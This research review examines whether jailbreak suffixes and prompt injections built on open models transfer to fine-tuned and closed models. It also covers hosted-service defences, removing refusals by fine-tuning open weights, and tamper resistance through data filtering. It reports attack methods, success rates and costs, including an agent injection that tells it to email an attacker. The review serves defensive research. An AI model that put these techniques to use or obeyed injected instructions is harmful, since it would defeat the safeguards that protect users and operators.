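A company that builds on an open model usually fine-tunes it on examples of its intended work. These examples may teach the model programming or customer service, but there is little reason to expect them to change how it responds to an adversarial suffix. Tan and colleagues tested whether the original model's weaknesses remain after fine-tuning.

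They started with eight released chat models, all with safety training, and made five fine-tuned versions of each. Two versions learned from general instructions, two from programming tasks and one from school mathematics. The researchers then tried to get these versions to answer 100 harmful requests. The table shows average success rates in percent for GCG and for a stronger attack that Tan and colleagues designed to survive fine-tuning:

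| Released model | GCG directly on the fine-tuned versions | GCG on the released model | GCG on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B | Stronger attack on the released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.4 | 24.4 | 40.2 | 69.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 29.6 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 62.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 34.8 | 12.4 | 1.4 | 75.8 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 43.8 | 17.2 | 19.0 | 89.0 |
| Qwen-7B | 48.4 | 17.8 | 9.0 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.0 | 30.0 | 2.8 | 86.2 |
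| Gemma-7B | 65.0 | 24.4 | 9.8 | 67.2 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 70.2 | 39.6 | 21.8 | 85.6 |

GCG succeeded half the time on average when the attacker had the fine-tuned weights, and 22% of the time when the attacker had only the released model. Fine-tuning therefore blocked more than half of the attacks, but far from all.

Suffixes made on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B (version 1.5, a fine-tuned Llama 2) succeeded 40.2% of the time on other versions of Llama-2-7B but only 0.6% of the time on versions of Llama-2-13B. Meta made both Llama 2 models in much the same way but trained their weights separately, so a common developer and similar training were not enough for these suffixes to carry over. Part of the gap may be because Llama-2-13B is harder to attack in general, as its versions also had the lowest success rate in the direct attacks. Contrary to the overall pattern, the suffixes from Llama-2-7B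 and Vicuna-7B worked slightly better on DeepSeek's versions than suffixes made on DeepSeek itself.

The stronger attack succeeded between 63% and 89% of the time, more often than GCG did even with the fine-tuned weights. It also depended less on having the model the target was built from. When Tan and colleagues prepared it on one released model and used it on versions of another, it often still succeeded more than 60% of the time. Matching the model to the target usually gave the best results, but hiding which model a product came from would offer only limited protection.

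The researchers also used the released Llama-2-7B's activations to predict whether a prompt would still work after fine-tuning, and they were right about 75% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret, because if prompts carried over as rarely as they did with GCG in the table, always predicting failure would be about as accurate. The success of the stronger attack, which uses these predictions, is better evidence that the activations contain useful information.

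Other ways of adapting a model made little difference. The stronger attack succeeded 54% to 76% of the time after additional RLHF and 57% to 86% of the time on models with compressed weights. It succeeded 66% to 85% of the time on versions made with LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original weights as they are and trains a small set of additional numbers, called an adapter, which the software adds to them:

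adapted weights = original weights + small correction

### When attacks don't carry over

Du and colleagues report an apparently opposite result for LoRA. They made suffixes on Qwen2.5-7B, LLaMA-3-8B and Vicuna-13B, and these often worked on the models they were made for. None worked on versions of the same models with a LoRA adapter, although the adapters had at most about 0.1% as many parameters as the models.

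The purpose of the adapters probably explains the difference. Tan and colleagues trained theirs on ordinary instructions, while Du and colleagues trained theirs to protect the model against suffix searches. This defence, called Snare, steers the search towards rare "trap" tokens, which either fail to produce a harmful answer or make the prompt easy to recognise. The training also makes harmful answers less likely when these tokens are present.

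Both teams appear to have tested the same variant of GCG, which was designed to transfer better. In Tan and colleagues' tests, it succeeded 29% of the time on ordinary fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and 36% of the time on those of Qwen2.5-7B, even though such fine-tuning can change every weight. Du and colleagues report no successes against versions of these models protected by a tiny adapter trained to stop attacks. The requests were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the aim of the training matters more than how many weights it changes.

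Du and colleagues count successes in a way that makes some of their other results look better. They leave out harmful answers if the prompt contains a trap token, because a company could detect the token. When they ran the transfer attack directly on the protected models, it produced harmful answers in 30% of attempts, but every prompt contained a trap token, so the reported rate is zero. This counting rule matters less for suffixes made on the original models, because there is no particular reason for those suffixes to contain trap tokens. The detection also wrongly flagged some harmless texts, only 0.23% on the Qwen and Llama models but about 5% on Vicuna.

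Tan and colleagues propose a different defence for companies that fine-tune open models. Before fine-tuning, the company secretly changes the weights in a way that doesn't affect the model's answers. For example, a calculation that multiplies its input by 3 and then by 4 gives the same result if those weights become 6 and 2. But the same training examples would then change the two weights by different amounts than before, so fine-tuning leads to a different model.

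In tests on versions of four models, the defence cut the stronger attack's success rate from 67–89% to 18–31% without noticeably harming performance on ordinary tasks. Six existing defences did much less. A filter for unnatural text had no effect, and the success rate stayed above 47% with each of the others.

The rearrangement works surprisingly well. Until fine-tuning begins, the rearranged model gives exactly the same answers as the public one, so the same attacks work on it. All the protection has to come from fine-tuning taking a different course, so a company that fine-tunes only lightly might get less of it. The rearrangement must also stay secret. When Tan and colleagues guessed it at random, the best of ten guesses succeeded about 30% of the time on average, and each guess took about 12 hours of GPU time. An attacker who obtained the company's weights could probably approximate the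 rearrangement closely.

### What this means for companies

Tan and colleagues note that businesses widely use Llama 3 models for customer service, document processing and programming, so many companies could be affected. However, the researchers did not test any commercial products. Their own fine-tuned versions were vulnerable, but these were small, older models without the filters and monitoring that a commercial service may have.

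The test also measured only whether a model would give harmful answers. Someone who wants such answers can get them from their own copy of the open model and has little reason to attack a company's version. A product is a more attractive target if it can do something the public model can't, such as read customers' records or issue refunds. Adversarial prompts might carry over for those purposes too, but the test doesn't show how often.

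A company can find out how exposed it is by downloading the model it started from, preparing attacks on that model and trying them on its own product before release. It should repeat the test after changing the underlying model, because a new base may bring different weaknesses. Limiting what the model can do also helps, since a prompt can't make a customer-service assistant issue a refund if the software requires a person's approval.

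### Open siblings of closed models

Some companies publish open models alongside their closed ones, as Google does with Gemma and Gemini, and OpenAI with gpt-oss and its GPT services. Gemma might be an unusually good surrogate for Gemini if Google trained both on similar data or used one to teach the other.

Neither Angell and colleagues nor Du and colleagues tested whether Gemma's relationship to Gemini helps attacks carry over. Angell and colleagues attacked only open models. Du and colleagues attacked closed Gemini and GPT models, but with suffixes made on Qwen, Llama and Vicuna. The suffixes made on Qwen2.5-7B worked on 22% of requests to Gemini 2.0 Flash, and those made on LLaMA-3-8B worked on 20%. To show that the relationship helps, suffixes made on Gemma would have to do clearly better than these, and the surrogate models being compared would have to be about equally hard to break.

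Results for open models from the same developer are mixed. Zou and colleagues found that suffixes made only on Vicuna-7B nearly always worked on larger Vicuna models, but all the Vicuna models were trained on the same kind of conversations and had weak refusals. In the Llama-2 family, suffixes made on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna hardly ever worked on versions of Llama-2-13B.

How an open model is trained may therefore matter more for transfer than which company released it. An open model trained on a closed model's answers would probably be a better surrogate for it than one trained separately. But keeping such a model private wouldn't stop attackers from making their own imitation. Angell and colleagues needed only 52,000 harmless answers from each target to improve a surrogate, and any paying customer can get such answers from a closed model.

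## How well transferred attacks work on current models

In 2023, suffixes made on Vicuna worked on about a third of harmful requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GCG suffixes still break GPT-3.5 in 2026, but they rarely work on newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Some other attacks prepared on open models do work on recent closed ones, and Google's models have been easier to attack than their rivals in several tests. Outsiders see only a model's replies, so they can't easily tell whether the rates fell because the company trained the model better, added filters or blocked particular strings.

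### Early doubts

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated Zou and colleagues' searches on Vicuna and Guanaco and studied how suffixes transferred among 13 open models. They ran each search three times and reported the average, whereas Zou and colleagues had reported the better of two Vicuna suffixes. They used a classifier called Llama Guard to judge the answers, and subtracted each model's success rate without a suffix so that they didn't credit the suffix with answers the model would have given anyway.

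The suffixes worked to some extent on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling-7B, they had no effect on average. This is a poor result for the attack, because the test used the same 25 requests as the search for the suffixes.

The Llama 2, Gemma and Starling models were all trained on preferences, through RLHF or a related method that learns directly from people's choices between answers. They were hard to break even when Meade and colleagues ran the search on them directly. Three suffixes made on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised that model's rate of harmful answers by only four percentage points on average. Two of the three suffixes made on the 7B and 13B versions together never worked on either. Zou and colleagues' high success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat may therefore have come from a lucky run.

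Models trained only on example answers were much easier to break. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned one such model on answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat. Without an attack, it gave harmful answers to 0.2% of requests on five safety tests, compared with 0% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 12% for Vicuna-7B. But searches for attacks on models of this type needed fewer steps and produced harmful answers more often. Training a model to copy another's refusals evidently doesn't make those refusals as hard to overcome, which supports the suspicion that Vicuna was an easy test.

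But preference training doesn't explain every result. OpenChat-3.5-7B resisted the suffixes without it. GPT-3.5 had been through preference training and was still vulnerable when Meade and colleagues repeated that part of the 2023 experiment, though they saw little transfer to GPT-4. Despite their paper's broader title, they argue only that GCG doesn't reliably find suffixes that work on many models, and they accept that such suffixes may exist.

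### New attacks on old targets

Many papers from 2026 still test closed models that are years old. In *TAO-Attack*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) used an improved search method to make a suffix on a 7B version of Vicuna, then tried it once on each request. GPT-4 Turbo and human reviewers checked the answers. The suffix worked on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but on only 8% of those to GPT-4 Turbo, 6% to Gemini 1.5 Flash and 4% to Gemini 2 Flash. The success rates for the original GCG were 30%, 0%, 4% and 0%, respectively. The improved search therefore added 52 percentage points on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest target, and at most 8 on the others.

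Rajput and colleagues (2026) report in *SALSA* attack success rates of 99% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 45% on GPT-4o. They used a small model trained on existing GCG suffixes to write new ones, and counted a request as a success if any of 100 suffixes worked. An open classifier from OpenAI judged the answers. If all requests to GPT-4o were equally vulnerable, a success rate of 0.6% per suffix would produce the 45%.

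Results in the same paper suggest that Vicuna is still of some use to attackers. An older suffix generator, AmpleGCG-Plus, succeeded on 1% of requests to GPT-4o when trained on suffixes made using Llama-2-13B. Adding suffixes made using Vicuna and Guanaco raised this to 22%, again with 100 tries per request.

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, compared old and newer targets under the same conditions. They sent 100 harmful requests up to 15 times each, using the classifier from HarmBench as the judge. The table shows the percentage of requests that produced at least one harmful answer:

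| What the researchers sent | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 83 | 7 | 22 | 56 | 7 | 5 |
| GCG | 100 | 42 | 40 | 99 | 15 | 2 |
| DSN | 93 | 97 | 30 | 94 | 13 | 2 |
| AmpleGCG | 98 | 19 | 26 | 98 | 16 | 5 |
| I-GCG | 91 | 3 | 8 | 74 | 8 | 2 |
| Adaptive | 100 | 2 | 100 | 100 | 9 | 44 |

GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to more than half of the requests without any attack, so a 99% success rate on it is weak evidence of an attack's quality. GCG raised GPT-4o's rate of harmful answers only from 7% to 15%. Claude Sonnet 4 complied slightly less often with GCG suffixes than without them, but the difference was only three requests and could be due to chance.

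The GCG row may understate what an attacker could do with new suffixes. Luo and Han tried five, but Zou and colleagues had already published two of them, and companies have had years to block those two. The "Adaptive" attack was far more successful on Claude Sonnet 4, at 44%, but it combines a suffix with a prompt template, so the suffix may account for little of that success.

Some attacks don't require a surrogate. A set of ready-made templates that disguise the request succeeded on 98% of requests to GPT-4o and 60% of those to Claude Sonnet 4, with up to 36 tries each.

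Luo and Han also considered testing the strongest closed models, but in trial runs the attacks almost never succeeded on them, which left too little to compare. They chose weaker targets for that reason and because of cost. If other researchers choose their targets the same way, published success rates will make closed models look easier to attack than the leading ones are.

### Instructions hidden in an agent's data

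An AI agent is a model that can use tools such as email or a calendar. In a prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in something the agent will read, hoping it will follow them instead of the user's. For example, a user might ask an agent who is coming to an event, and the calendar entry might contain an instruction to email the attacker.

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, used GCG to make such instructions more effective. Their surrogate was Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. They took strings that had worked on it at least some of the time and tried them on seven other models. Judging the results required no opinion about harmfulness, because a program checked whether the agent had carried out the attacker's order, such as sending the email. Some strings were made for one particular task, and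 others were meant to work on many. The table gives success rates in percent:

| Target | Strings for one task | Strings for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the surrogate) | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2 | under 2 |

The attacks still worked fairly often on a Qwen model almost 60 times larger than the surrogate, so size alone doesn't explain why they failed on closed models. Hofer and colleagues conclude that GCG strings mostly work within one model family. This agrees with the evidence that similar models share weaknesses, but their experiment can't separate family from other causes. All the targets from other families were closed models, whose owners may also have filtered the input or trained the models to ignore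 such orders. Testing an open model from another family would have helped tell these explanations apart.

The experiment also raises doubts about how much GCG's gradients help in this setting. Hofer and colleagues ran a version of the search that picked replacement tokens at random instead of using the gradient. On part of the test, it succeeded about 33% of the time on Qwen3-4B, compared with about 25% for ordinary GCG. The random version still used the model's output probabilities to decide which replacements to keep, so it can't be run through a chat window.

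### Attacks that still carry over

Some attacks prepared on open models have worked much better on recent closed ones. *JailBound* (2026), a paper from November, reports these success rates for jailbreak prompts made on Qwen2.5-14B:

| Company | Model and success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5: 24.2; Claude Sonnet 4.5: 20.8; Claude Opus 4.5: 17.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 36.3; GPT-4.1: 29.5; GPT-5.1: 32.9 |
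| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 39.2; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 36.2; Gemini 3 Pro: 47.5 |

JailBound succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 20.8% of the time in this experiment, while the attack tested by Hofer and colleagues succeeded against the same model less than 2% of the time. The two rates measure different things, because JailBound had to produce a harmful answer and Hofer's attack had to make an agent take a specific action. Zhang and colleagues also found that judges of harmful answers can disagree widely. Even so, these results make it unsafe to conclude from GCG's failures that transfer no longer works.

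Newer models weren't always safer in this test. GPT-5.1 was slightly easier to attack than GPT-4.1, and Gemini 3 Pro was the easiest closed target. Prompts that the search had tuned most aggressively to Qwen did worse on all nine models, for example 13.7% against 21.3% on Claude Opus 4.5. *JailBound* suggests overfitting as a possible reason, and Zou and colleagues also used overfitting to explain why longer searches transferred less.

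*LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) reports that its best attack succeeded on 46.67% of requests to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 18.67% of requests to the newer GPT-5. Every earlier attack in the comparison failed completely on GPT-5, although two of them succeeded on more than 40% of requests to GPT-4.1. A new model that resists every known attack in a test can therefore still be vulnerable to the next one.

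In contrast to Hofer's results, *SEAL* (2026), a study of attacks on agents through tampered tools, reports that strings made on small open models remained effective on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5. Strings made on Qwen models worked well on Llama models, but those made on Llama worked less well on Qwen, which was harder to attack. As in Ball and colleagues' experiment, attacks transferred better from the surrogate that was harder to break.

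Transfer is much more reliable with pictures. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) describes a way to alter a picture so that a model mistakes it for another picture chosen by the attacker. The attack succeeded 66.7% of the time on average against five recent closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The best earlier method averaged 45.2%. The results show that closed models of late 2026 still share exploitable weaknesses with models that attackers can download. They don't show how often pictures could make closed models help with crimes, since misreading a harmless picture breaks no rule that the models have learned.

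### Large differences between companies

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading closed models in July for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. They combined known jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random prompts and 500 designed by experts. They left out GCG and other attacks that search for a prompt against a particular model. They called a prompt universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

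| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random prompts | Among 500 expert prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The team estimates that random search, without a surrogate model, would find a universal jailbreak for about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who fails on Claude can try another company's model, so how much the strongest service protects the public depends largely on the weakest capable one.

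The results also cast doubt on age as an explanation for success rates, because all four models were recent and two were still easy to break. Google's models were also the most vulnerable closed targets in the tests by Hofer and colleagues and in *JailBound*. They may have weaker safeguards than their rivals, or they may have more in common with Qwen, the surrogate in both experiments. The leaderboard is evidence for weaker safeguards, because its attacks didn't depend on a surrogate.

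### What a hosted service can do

A company that hosts a model can check each prompt before the model sees it and each answer before the user does. A GCG suffix is an easy thing to look for because it is mostly gibberish. A small language model can measure how unusual a text is by averaging over its tokens:

score = −(1/n) · [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

A text scores 3.0 if the model gives each token a probability of about 1 in 20, and 10.4 if each token's probability is 1 in 32,000. The filter rejects texts that score above a chosen limit.

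Jain and colleagues set the limit so that all the plain harmful requests in AdvBench would pass. The filter then caught practically every prompt with a GCG suffix, on all five models they tested. When they made the search also aim for ordinary-looking text, it had difficulty producing suffixes that both passed the filter and worked. But the filter also flagged 6% of normal instructions on average, or 9% in a stricter version that checks ten tokens at a time. Jain and colleagues consider this rate too high to justify rejecting flagged prompts outright, but a company could check those prompts more closely. It could also have another model reword them, which is likely to destroy a suffix that depends on exact tokens.

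Most current jailbreaks are readable, so this filter does little against them. In Luo and Han's tests, it reduced the success of five attacks by an average of only 19%.

Classifiers that detect harmful content are more useful. Some check only the prompt, and others also check the answer. The search optimizes a suffix only to make a chatbot comply, so a transferred suffix is not especially likely to fool a separate classifier. If the chatbot does write something harmful, a classifier that checks answers can examine the whole response.

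Luo and Han measured how well combinations of such defences protected two smaller models from 2026. The reductions in the table are averages over the five attacks. They also sent 250 harmless prompts, some of which sound dangerous, and counted how many the system refused. Without the defences, neither model refused any of them. The delay was measured on a small Llama model running on one processor.

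| Defence | GPT-5.4-mini: reduction in attack success | GPT-5.4-mini: harmless prompts refused | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: reduction in attack success | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: harmless prompts refused | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two prompt classifiers | 90.4% | 1.2% | 84.8% | 1.2% | none |
| Two prompt and two answer classifiers | 92.3% | 8.0% | 96.1% | 7.2% | 0.48 s |
| Two prompt and three answer classifiers, plus a safety reminder in the prompt | 100.0% | 7.6% | 96.3% | 8.0% | 2.16 s |

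For GPT-5.4-mini, adding two answer classifiers hardly improved protection but raised wrong refusals from 3 to 20 out of 250 prompts. The comparison is imperfect because the two setups used slightly different prompt classifiers. Ordinary users would probably see fewer wrong refusals, because few of their questions sound dangerous. But the attacks in the test were not designed to get past these defences, and research that Luo and Han cite shows that attacks adapted to specific defences can bypass some of them.

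A company can also train the model itself to resist attacks. The HarmBench team's training against GCG worked well against that attack but less well against others. Jain and colleagues found that the methods that work for image classifiers don't carry over directly to language models, partly because generating each training example takes so much computation. Wrong refusals are also harder to avoid with training than with a filter, because a company can adjust a filter's threshold in minutes but has to retrain the model.

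Hosts can also respond to attacks after release. Timm and colleagues report that providers patch widely circulated jailbreaks, so exact copies soon stop working. The team therefore rewrote published techniques instead of copying them. Luo and Han note that Anthropic may apply stricter filters to accounts that repeatedly break its rules. Sending hundreds of suffixes from one account could trigger these filters, which complicates research because a prompt that worked early in an experiment may fail later only because the account is being filtered more strictly.

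None of these measures depends on keeping surrogate models away from attackers. They also work on jailbreaks that people write by hand, which is a reason to use them whether or not transfer remains a serious threat. Timm and colleagues recommend using several at once, including checks on a model's reasoning and internal activations, so that one can catch attacks that another misses.

### Many tries and help from the target

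An attacker who can try many suffixes can succeed even if each one rarely works. The suffixes that Rajput and colleagues generated worked on Llama-2-13B for 5% of requests when they tried one per request, 48% when they tried 15, and 96% when they tried 100. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the rates for 15 and 100 suffixes would be 54% and 99%, so the attempts were nearly independent. Zou and colleagues' three suffixes, by contrast, tended to fail on the same requests.

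Repeated attempts take little computation when attackers do most of the work on a surrogate model. Ehghaghi and colleagues prepared suffixes on Qwen3-8B that got harmful answers from a closed model for 15% of requests, using a fraction of the computation of a normal search. The host's monitoring is then a bigger obstacle than the computation needed to make suffixes.

Attackers can also learn from the target's replies, without access to its weights. Hofer and colleagues tested one such method, TAP, in which a language model writes an attack and revises it based on the target's response. On GPT-5, TAP's attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time, compared with less than 1% for transferred GCG strings. The version of TAP that looked for attacks suited to many tasks succeeded at least once on 30% of the tasks over four separate searches. On Qwen3-4B, TAP's success rate was 45.2% and GCG's was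 24.1%, even though GCG had full access to that model.

*Climbing the Hill* (2026) shows how much more an attacker can gain by training on a target's responses. The paper describes a language model that learns to write prompt injections. Training on GPT-5.6 Terra raised its success rate within ten tries on that model from 6.1% to 45.0%. But what it learned from this closed model also transferred poorly, even to another model in the same family. The trained attacker succeeded within ten tries in only 7.3% of cases on GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model it had never trained on.

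Attackers can also use open models to write attack prompts. Luo and Han used Vicuna-13B this way in two attacks that need no surrogate, TAP and ReNeLLM, with up to 80 tries per request. On GPT-4o, TAP succeeded for 36% of requests and ReNeLLM for 87%. On Claude Sonnet 4, the rates were 17% and 12%. A closed model may refuse to write attacks, as GPT-5-mini sometimes did for Hofer and colleagues, and its owner can see what the user is doing. But stronger models write better attacks. TAP's attacks for many tasks succeeded against Qwen3-4B 45.2% of the time when GPT-5 wrote them and 10.7% when GPT-5-mini did. Better open models could therefore help attackers even if suffixes made on them stopped working on closed models.

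## Changing the weights: how safeguards are removed and what resists removal

Someone who only wants harmful answers from an open-weight model can alter their own copy until it stops refusing, without needing a surrogate model or an adversarial suffix. Researchers call this tampering. Developers can do little about it after release, so they have to build countermeasures into the model beforehand or account for the risk when deciding whether to publish it.

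### Why refusals come off easily

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can leave out the filters that surround a hosted model, so the only remaining safeguard is the model's trained tendency to refuse.

The tendency to refuse is shallow. A model gets most of its knowledge from the first, long stage of training, and later refusal training mainly teaches it when to withhold that knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which fine-tuning put a "wrapper" over a model's abilities without removing them, and a little more fine-tuning brought them back. Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply fits this description.

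A user can get past the safeguards by training the model slightly further, until it is more likely to comply than refuse. A user can also suppress the refusal direction in the model's activations as it runs, without changing the weights. Casper and colleagues, in their 2026 review of open problems, add that removing some of the weights or merging two models can also weaken safeguards. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own harmless documents may accidentally weaken the refusals without noticing.

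OpenAI tested the removal of safeguards on its open model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes extra reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, while scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, stayed about the same. On a set of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scores zero because it always refuses. A version given both this training and further training in biology scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. Part of that gain came from new ability and part from no longer refusing.

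OpenAI's researchers had better tools than most people, but tampering doesn't require them. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and some to carry out malicious tasks. Altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The review estimates that even an attack of several thousand steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. (A step is one adjustment of the weights, after the model has processed a small batch of examples.)

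### Training a model to resist tampering

If ordinary refusal training is too shallow, a developer could try to train a model whose safeguards survive further training. The best-known attempt is TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues published in 2024. The method simulates the attack during training. In outline, the program fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model as an attacker would and measures how much harmful ability comes back. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. The quantity to minimise has roughly this form:

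loss on ordinary tasks + λ · harmful ability after a simulated attack

The number λ sets how much ordinary performance the developer is willing to give up for protection.

O'Brien and colleagues report that two later evaluations, by Che and colleagues and by Qi and colleagues, found that TAR resisted fine-tuning attacks poorly. It also made the models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. O'Brien's group left TAR out of its own experiments because the method is resource-intensive and hard to get working.

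Such methods are probably brittle because they prepare a model for a narrow class of attacks, while a real attacker can change the training examples, the size of each adjustment or the whole method. Casper and colleagues write that inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but that defences have withstood only several hundred training steps when other researchers attacked them. The gap is smaller than it sounds, since 10,000 examples make only 625 steps at 16 examples per step, but several hundred steps is still very little. The methods that lasted longer tended to harm the model's general knowledge.

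Circuit breaking trains small adapters that leave the model's activations alone on harmless text but scramble them on harmful text, so that the model can't use the relevant knowledge. Researchers sometimes combine it with latent adversarial training, which trains the model to behave well while a program pushes its activations towards bad behaviour. Earlier comparisons had found circuit breaking the most tamper-resistant method of this kind, so O'Brien's group used it as a baseline, both with and without latent adversarial training.

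### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

An attacker can't uncover knowledge that a model never acquired. To test whether filtering the training data is a sturdier safeguard, O'Brien and colleagues, mostly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights, about as many as the smallest LLaMA, and processed 550 billion tokens. The team trained one model on the full dataset and the others on versions from which they had removed documents on biology that could be relevant to weapons.

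The filter has two stages. First, a program keeps every document that contains fewer than two words from a list of terms such as "pathogen". More than 90% of the collection passes this stage. A small language model, trained partly on documents labelled by experts, then checks the rest. The check took less than 1% as much computation as training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and discarded every document with two or more listed terms, about 8% of the main collection, including a lot of harmless biology.

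The team measured the models' knowledge with a public multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original test, so the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In a second version, the model had to rate each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and their general knowledge and common sense didn't suffer.

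The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subjects. This took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, which would cost roughly $140 if each rents for $4 an hour. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the other defences. Other attacks gave more mixed results:

| Attack | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
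|---|---|---|
| GCG suffixes | Better on average | Worse on average |
| Sixteen example questions with answers in the prompt | Some protection | Better protection |
| Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text | Protection unaffected | Protection soon lost |
| Fine-tuning on text about the missing subjects | Resists for up to 10,000 steps | Gives way much sooner |
| A text containing the answer in the prompt | No protection | Good protection |
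| Fine-tuning and a text containing the answer | No protection | No protection |

Filtering holds up best against changes to the weights, and circuit breaking holds up best against changes to the prompt. Models with both defences resisted the example questions better than models with filtering alone, but none resisted the combined attack in the last row.

O'Brien's group also tried teaching models false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet insert errors into the scientific papers and added the altered versions to the training data. This brought no clear benefit over filtering, and further training on the false papers often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that even wrong biology helped the models guess what a right answer looks like.

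Filtering the training data limits what a model knows about specific subjects, but it does not prevent bad behaviour in general. When other teams removed toxic and other harmful text, their models sometimes became easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that being rude or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special knowledge, so a model can learn these behaviours from almost any text, whereas relatively few documents contain the details of virology. A filtered model can therefore lose its refusals as easily as any other. It will then try to help with a biological weapon, but it will know less about the subject.

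Filtering training data had less encouraging results for OpenAI's gpt-oss. The company used an existing filter for weapons-related material and cut several biology collections to about half their size. To see whether the cut mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. After training to remove refusals, the two models did about equally well on biology.

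This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*. A model that sees half as many biology papers can still learn what the papers have in common, whereas O'Brien's group tried to remove every relevant document. Gpt-oss also has about 17 times as many weights as O'Brien's models, and Casper and colleagues don't know whether larger models, which learn more from each document, need stricter filtering. O'Brien's models were too weak to settle this, because the team stopped training once the unfiltered one got half of the original biology test right.

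### Putting the missing knowledge back

The main objection to filtering is that an attacker can supply what the developer left out. The experiments confirm this for documents, since a filtered model given the abstract of a relevant paper answered questions about it roughly as well as an unfiltered model. Many people now run models with a search tool, so a single search may be enough to find the missing text.

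O'Brien's group replies that the model adds little, because anyone who can find the right document with a search tool could also read it without the model. This is convincing for single facts but less so for a long project, where the model might find, connect and explain hundreds of documents that a novice couldn't follow. But human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and a model without background knowledge may also search less well. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

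Further training is the other way to restore knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not much computing, since someone who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands. They argue that finding good text to train on is harder. The biology test, its accompanying collection of 24,453 documents, and similar material on other subjects together cost more than $200,000 to make, and the biology documents are fairly harmless. Assembling dangerous material could cost tens of thousands of dollars and would require expert help. A lone amateur would probably fail, but a state or a well-funded group might succeed.

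Another weakness in the reply is that only the first attacker has to collect the text and retrain the model. That person can then upload the result for others to use, as people have done with thousands of models without refusals. Even so, few people have both the expertise to assemble such a collection and a reason to share the retrained model. Filtering therefore seems worthwhile as a delay and a deterrent, particularly since it takes so little computing. The size of the delay is unknown, since nobody has established how the effort of collecting the text relates to the harm a retrained model could do.

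### Hacking skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Biology is well suited to filtering because most users never need the dangerous parts. Hacking is harder to separate from useful work because attackers look for the same flaws in a program as the people who repair it, and both skills build on ordinary programming.

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published a rare measurement of what filtering can do here. As Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports, the company removed hacking-related material from the training of its new open model. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the test that followed. The model receives a program's source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw in it, and must use the flaw to run code of its own. It has three attempts. The flaws are real ones, in widely used software such as the Linux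 kernel. Moonshot reported these results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
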